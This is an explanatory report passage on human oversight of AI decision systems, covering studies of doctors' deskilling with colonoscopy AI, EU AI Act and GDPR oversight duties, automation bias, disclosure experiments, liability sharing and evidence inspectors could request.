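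Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away.

| Examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

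Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. Detecting a fall as large as the Polish one takes about 820 examinations in each period, according to the sample-size formula. The experienced doctors did more than 1,000 in each, so the trial had a fair chance of detecting such a fall among them. The results are still consistent with a smaller fall, to about 23%.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss might therefore be temporary. That would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of ability, since doctors who expect the AI back the next day may look less carefully without it. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have taken little notice of an AI that didn't help them, and so never formed a habit of relying on it.

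*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a single centre for three years and found that detection without AI held steady among 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. But Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may get better with practice over such a long period, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that deskilling has no established remedy and that researchers need more studies to confirm the effect. To check for deskilling among its own staff, a hospital can record their results for several months before introducing an AI, then keep switching it off on randomly chosen days. Comparing the AI-free days with the earlier records would reveal any decline, and recording patients' age, reason for referral and examination time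 would help show whether the AI caused it.

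## Meeting and enforcing legal duties of human oversight

A hospital may study how its doctors use AI in order to improve decisions. In the European Union, it will soon have legal duties as well. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots.

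The Act divides the duties of human oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys software that recommends which loans to approve, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions that let them interpret and use the output properly, including the system's accuracy, its limitations and the oversight it needs |
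| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision to a person whom the decision seriously affects, if that person asks |

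Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system, which the Act calls automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. The Act doesn't mention the opposite error, giving the AI too little weight. A provider that breaches Article 14 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

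### When the duties begin

The duties for loan and hiring software were due to begin in August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services. They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which would normally include an X-ray system.

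It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. Cuatrecasas describes the postponement as covering the part of the Act that contains Articles 13, 14 and 26 and the definition of a high-risk system. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so a rejected loan applicant might argue that it has applied since August 2026. The bank could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. Preparing explanations now would be safer for the bank, because data-protection law already requires them in some cases.

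Some other rules already apply. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI, and that national authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. In practice, enforcement depends on whether each country has set up its authority.

The delay gives standards bodies time to publish technical standards for the Act. A provider that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the duties the standard covers. In July 2026, Data Protection Report still described these standards as forthcoming, so a company designing loan software for 2027 has no official test of whether its users are sufficiently "aware". The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) calls for more openness about how the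 standards are written.

A company can't avoid the high-risk category just by having a person make the final decision. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems, not a reason to exempt them. But the Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as certain tools that check a decision someone has already made. Systems that profile people can't qualify, which rules out most credit scoring. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them, and suggest that providers should have to consider automation bias before claiming the exemption.

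### When a human decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU data-protection law that has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

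The SCHUFA case, decided in 2023, began when a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a bank could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

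The court set no numerical threshold for when a decision draws strongly on a score, but a bank could measure the score's influence. Suppose its officers refuse 97% of applicants with low scores, but only 60% when they review similar files without the score. That would be good evidence that the score determines the outcome in many cases, even though an officer signs every refusal.

This is a problem for banks with accurate systems. If an AI is right 98% of the time and officers can't identify its errors, they will make the best decisions by almost always following it. But the more consistently they do so, the stronger the argument that the decision is automated. The bank may then need to rely on one of the exceptions and offer a real way to contest the result. Telling officers to overrule the AI more often just to look independent would make their decisions worse.

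In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that this is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

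The bank's statement that it would have approved a loan if monthly debt payments had been $700 or less is an explanation of this kind. But the court requires an account of what was actually done, so a plausible explanation isn't enough. The bank also needs the explainability expert's check of the explanation against the model.

### Whether awareness reduces over-reliance

Laux and Ruschemeier see a serious risk that providers will try to meet the awareness duty just by putting a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. They argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, providers should have to take measures that make over-reliance less likely.

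The research gives little reason to expect a warning alone to achieve much. People can rate an AI assistant as unreliable and still follow its bad advice, and the Behavioural Insights Team knew of no study that had tested warnings to verify what an AI says. A warning also can't give a radiologist time to check a film, or show her that the AI's finding is based on the same cloudy patch she has already seen.

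Laux and Ruschemeier list many possible causes of automation bias, including tiredness, workload, training, accountability and screen design. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the rest. They argue that deployers should share the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, both for this reason and because Article 26 requires deployers to train and support overseers. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, so a court might disagree.

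The awareness duty could also make some decisions worse. Providers might protect themselves by encouraging users to doubt the AI, which would harm deployers and the people affected when users reject good advice. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues already gave the AI too little weight, so a general warning against over-reliance would have addressed the wrong error. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human mistakes to keep power in human hands. That choice is defensible, but lawmakers should make it with an estimate of how many mistakes it will cause.

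### Proving that bias affected a decision

Suppose a loan officer accepts an AI's recommendation and wrongly refuses an applicant. The refusal alone doesn't prove automation bias, because she might have refused him without the AI's advice. Laux and Ruschemeier note that proof usually requires many decisions and often an experiment, and that recreating the bank's working conditions would be slow and expensive. They consider expert testimony the most practical evidence for now. An expert could examine the screen, the training and the time spent on each decision.

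A comparison group would make such testimony more convincing. Suppose officers without AI wrongly refuse loans to 10 of every 100 applicants of a certain kind, while officers who see a wrong recommendation refuse 25. If the recommendation never prevents a wrongful refusal, it caused 15 of the 25, or 60%. Any of those 25 applicants could argue that the AI more likely than not caused his refusal. If the officers who saw the wrong recommendation had refused 18 instead, the share would be 8 out of 18, or 44%. None of the applicants could meet that standard on these figures alone, even though the AI had caused eight wrongful refusals.

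Even the 60% figure proves only that the AI influenced the decision. An officer who follows a normally accurate system may be acting sensibly when she accepts one of its errors. To show bias, an expert would need evidence that she gave the system more weight than its record justified.

The bank may not know which refusals were wrong, either, because applicants who never receive a loan can't show whether they would have repaid it. Discrimination is even harder to judge. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a provider says its hiring system should select women and men at similar rates, with the lower rate at least 80% of the higher. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. But with seven interviews and two groups of ten, one group must always get three or fewer, so the system would fail this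 test whichever applicants it picked.

An inspector would therefore need many more applications to judge whether the system is fair. Laux and Ruschemeier add that an overseer isn't bound by the provider's definition of fairness, because EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed ratios.

### The argument that oversight legitimises flawed systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies assign to them. The promise of a human check can then make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame its operators for its mistakes.

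Suppose a city's system wrongly flags many families for benefit fraud, and a caseworker reviews every flag. If she has five minutes per family and can't see why the system flagged them, she may catch few errors. Officials could still defend the system by citing her review. The review also makes the system easier to approve and lets the city blame her for the errors she misses.

One reply to Green's objection is that the AI Act requires more than human oversight. Providers must also manage risks and make their systems adequately accurate, so a caseworker's signature wouldn't legally excuse a bad system. This answers part of the objection, but regulators would still have to enforce those other duties, and they could be less inclined to when a caseworker is involved.

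Others might reply that families would be worse off without the caseworker, because they would have nobody to tell that the city's records were out of date. People do catch some errors. In the fact-checking experiment, they outperformed the AI on statements where its confidence was low, although keeping them in charge of every decision lowered overall accuracy. This is a reason to give people the cases where they help rather than every case.

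Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works and then submit both to public review, rather than simply remove the people overseeing it. The agency would bear the burden of proof before using the system, rather than a family trying to challenge a decision afterwards.

### Regulators' own experiments

Regulators can use behavioural experiments to check whether their rules are realistic. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre did this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study of 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair.

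The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but the professionals' own biases still influenced those decisions. In later interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to overrule the AI.

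Part of the problem may be that discrimination is often invisible in a single case. If a system recommends 50% of men and 40% of equally qualified women, each rejection can look reasonable. An overseer who sees one application at a time has little chance of noticing the gap, even if she is well aware of automation bias. Someone who compares hundreds of recommendations could find it easily.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested online whether different explanations helped consumers judge credit decisions that lenders had made with an algorithm's help. The explanation affected how well consumers could do this, but the effect depended on the kind of error. A regulator that prescribed one explanation format for every lender might therefore help consumers find mistakes in their data while making other errors harder to spot.

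### Disclosure and the market for lemons

Regulators can also require companies to disclose how good their systems are. When buyers can't tell good products from bad, economists call the market a "market for lemons", after the slang for a faulty used car. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested whether disclosure helps people choose between AI systems in such a market.

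In one experiment, 330 people recruited online made 30 decisions about images of skin, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AIs. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called "lemons", were right 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons.

Some people saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy label for each. The labels were imperfect because a third of the lemons had scored well in testing despite being trained on poor data. The table shows the expected accuracy of a system chosen at random, either from all the systems or from those with a high label. It also shows how many more decisions people got right with the labels, including the decisions they made themselves.

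| Lemons among the ten AIs | Expected accuracy, any AI | Expected accuracy, high label | Extra right answers per ten decisions with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. With six lemons, the labels therefore made delegating a better choice than deciding alone, when it would otherwise have been a worse one. With nine, even a system with a high label was usually worse than deciding alone, yet people still delegated about a third of their decisions. The labels didn't significantly change how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems when they did.

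Another 30 people were also offered nine bad AI systems and one good one, but they saw the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify the good one. They got about three more decisions right out of ten than people who saw only names. But they still relied on AI too little. They delegated only 58% of their decisions and got about five fewer right out of 30 than they would have by always using the good system.

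Erlei and colleagues suggest that simple disclosure rules may work better than detailed ones, but their results don't establish this. The fuller disclosure did much better in the only market where they tested both. It added just one piece of information, so the experiment couldn't show whether long documents overwhelm people. The simulated sellers also couldn't respond to the rules by choosing easier tests.

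Article 13 requires providers to supply accuracy figures. A system may score well on the provider's films and badly on a hospital's, so the figures should come with a description of the patients and equipment involved in the testing.

Disclosure to the person affected has a different purpose. A 2021 Quebec law, for example, requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions. Such notices risk causing the aversion that Lobel describes.

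### Sharing liability

Liability, the duty to pay for harm, could make both providers and users more careful. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study how they should share it. In a medical version of the model, an AI predicts whether a patient is ill, and a doctor decides how much effort to put into checking whether treatment would help. If the AI wrongly reports an illness and the doctor doesn't discover that treatment would be useless, the patient is harmed.

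If doctors judge the AI's accuracy correctly, the model makes them fully liable. They then have good reason to check, and will pay less for an inaccurate AI, which gives its maker a reason to improve it. But this arrangement breaks down if doctors overestimate the AI. In the model, the value a doctor sees in a thorough check is:

value of checking = her share of liability × error rate she believes in × chance that treatment would be useless × harm

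Suppose the AI wrongly reports illness in 10% of the patients it flags, treatment would be useless for half of patients, and the harm is 100 units. A fully liable doctor should value the check at 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 units. If she thinks the error rate is only 4%, she values the check at 2 units. If the law then moves half the liability to the AI's maker, she values it at 1 unit and has even less reason to check.

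Sharing liability between doctors and the AI's maker can still help. When doctors bear all the liability and overestimate how much each improvement reduces errors, the maker can profit from their mistake and will spend more on accuracy than the improvement is worth to society. Making the maker pay part of the damages reduces that incentive. The AI becomes somewhat less accurate, which can lead doctors to check its advice more. This may outweigh their weaker incentive to check when they bear less liability.

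If doctors instead underestimate the value of improvements, the maker invests too little in accuracy, and sharing liability could make this better or worse. So a regulator would need to know how doctors' beliefs change as the AI improves, which is hard to measure and probably varies between products. The model also assumes a single seller and doctors who never treat a patient the AI has cleared. It shows that automation bias can justify shared liability, but it doesn't determine how that liability should be divided.

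EU law has moved partly in this direction. Obidzinski and Oytana note that the EU extended its product liability rules to software in 2024 but withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in February 2025. The product rules cover harms such as injury and property damage, so they would help a patient injured by a defective system, but generally not an applicant denied a loan.

### Requiring tests with users

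A regulator could instead require evidence that people make better decisions with a system before anyone sells or uses it. This addresses oversight most directly, because it measures whether people catch the AI's errors and accept its good advice.

Such tests can be expensive, as the earlier example with about 154 doctors per group showed. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers would impose them on every high-risk system. They suggest that standards should at least require companies to follow current research, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have approved. A checklist would be cheaper, but a screen can include every recommended feature and still mislead people.

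| Tool | What it can improve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of oversight | Gives someone the authority to overrule or stop the AI | That person may lack the time or information to find its errors |
| Disclosure | Helps buyers avoid poor systems and people contest decisions | Doesn't ensure that anyone uses a good system well |
| Liability | Gives providers and users a reason to prevent harm | Requires proof of what caused the harm, and sharing it may reduce checking |
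| Required user tests | Shows whether a design improves decisions | Costly, and results may not last after an update or a change in workload |

A regulator could combine these tools by requiring user tests for systems whose errors would do serious harm, and making providers disclose the results. A hospital comparing two X-ray systems could then see how doctors performed with each one, as well as how accurate each was alone. The regulator should choose or check the test cases, since a provider has an incentive to pick cases where the errors are easy to spot.

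### Evidence an inspector could request

An inspector could use the following list to judge whether oversight works in practice. The list is inferred from the research and is not a legal requirement or part of an official standard.

| Evidence | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Results for people with and without the AI, separated by whether its advice was right or wrong | Whether overseers catch errors without rejecting too much good advice |
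| The AI's accuracy on the organisation's own cases, by type of case | Whether the provider's figures apply there, and where people most need to check |
| An audit of a random sample of accepted and overruled advice | How many errors get through, and how much good advice people reject |
| Time spent on each case, files opened and daily workload | Whether people could have checked what they approved |
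| Rules on overruling the AI, and what happened to staff who did so | Whether overseers have real authority |
| Recommendations and final decisions for different groups of people | Whether oversight reduces discrimination or adds to it |
| Explanations given to people affected, with a rerun of the model to check them | Whether the explanations are true |
| Tests repeated after each major update | Whether people still know where the AI fails |

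Some of these checks need only simple arithmetic. Suppose two loan officers approve or refuse 400 applications in an eight-hour day, which gives them 2.4 minutes for each one. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, they could have read at most 96, so a claim that they properly reviewed all 400 can't be true.

An inspector could also compare the gap in refusal rates between groups before and after human review. If the AI recommends refusing 30% of women and 20% of men, and the officers refuse 29% and 20%, they have removed only one percentage point of a ten-point gap. The gap might reflect real differences in income or debts. To find out, the inspector could give the officers pairs of test applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the AI's recommendation changes between the two and the officers follow it both times, their oversight isn't preventing discrimination.
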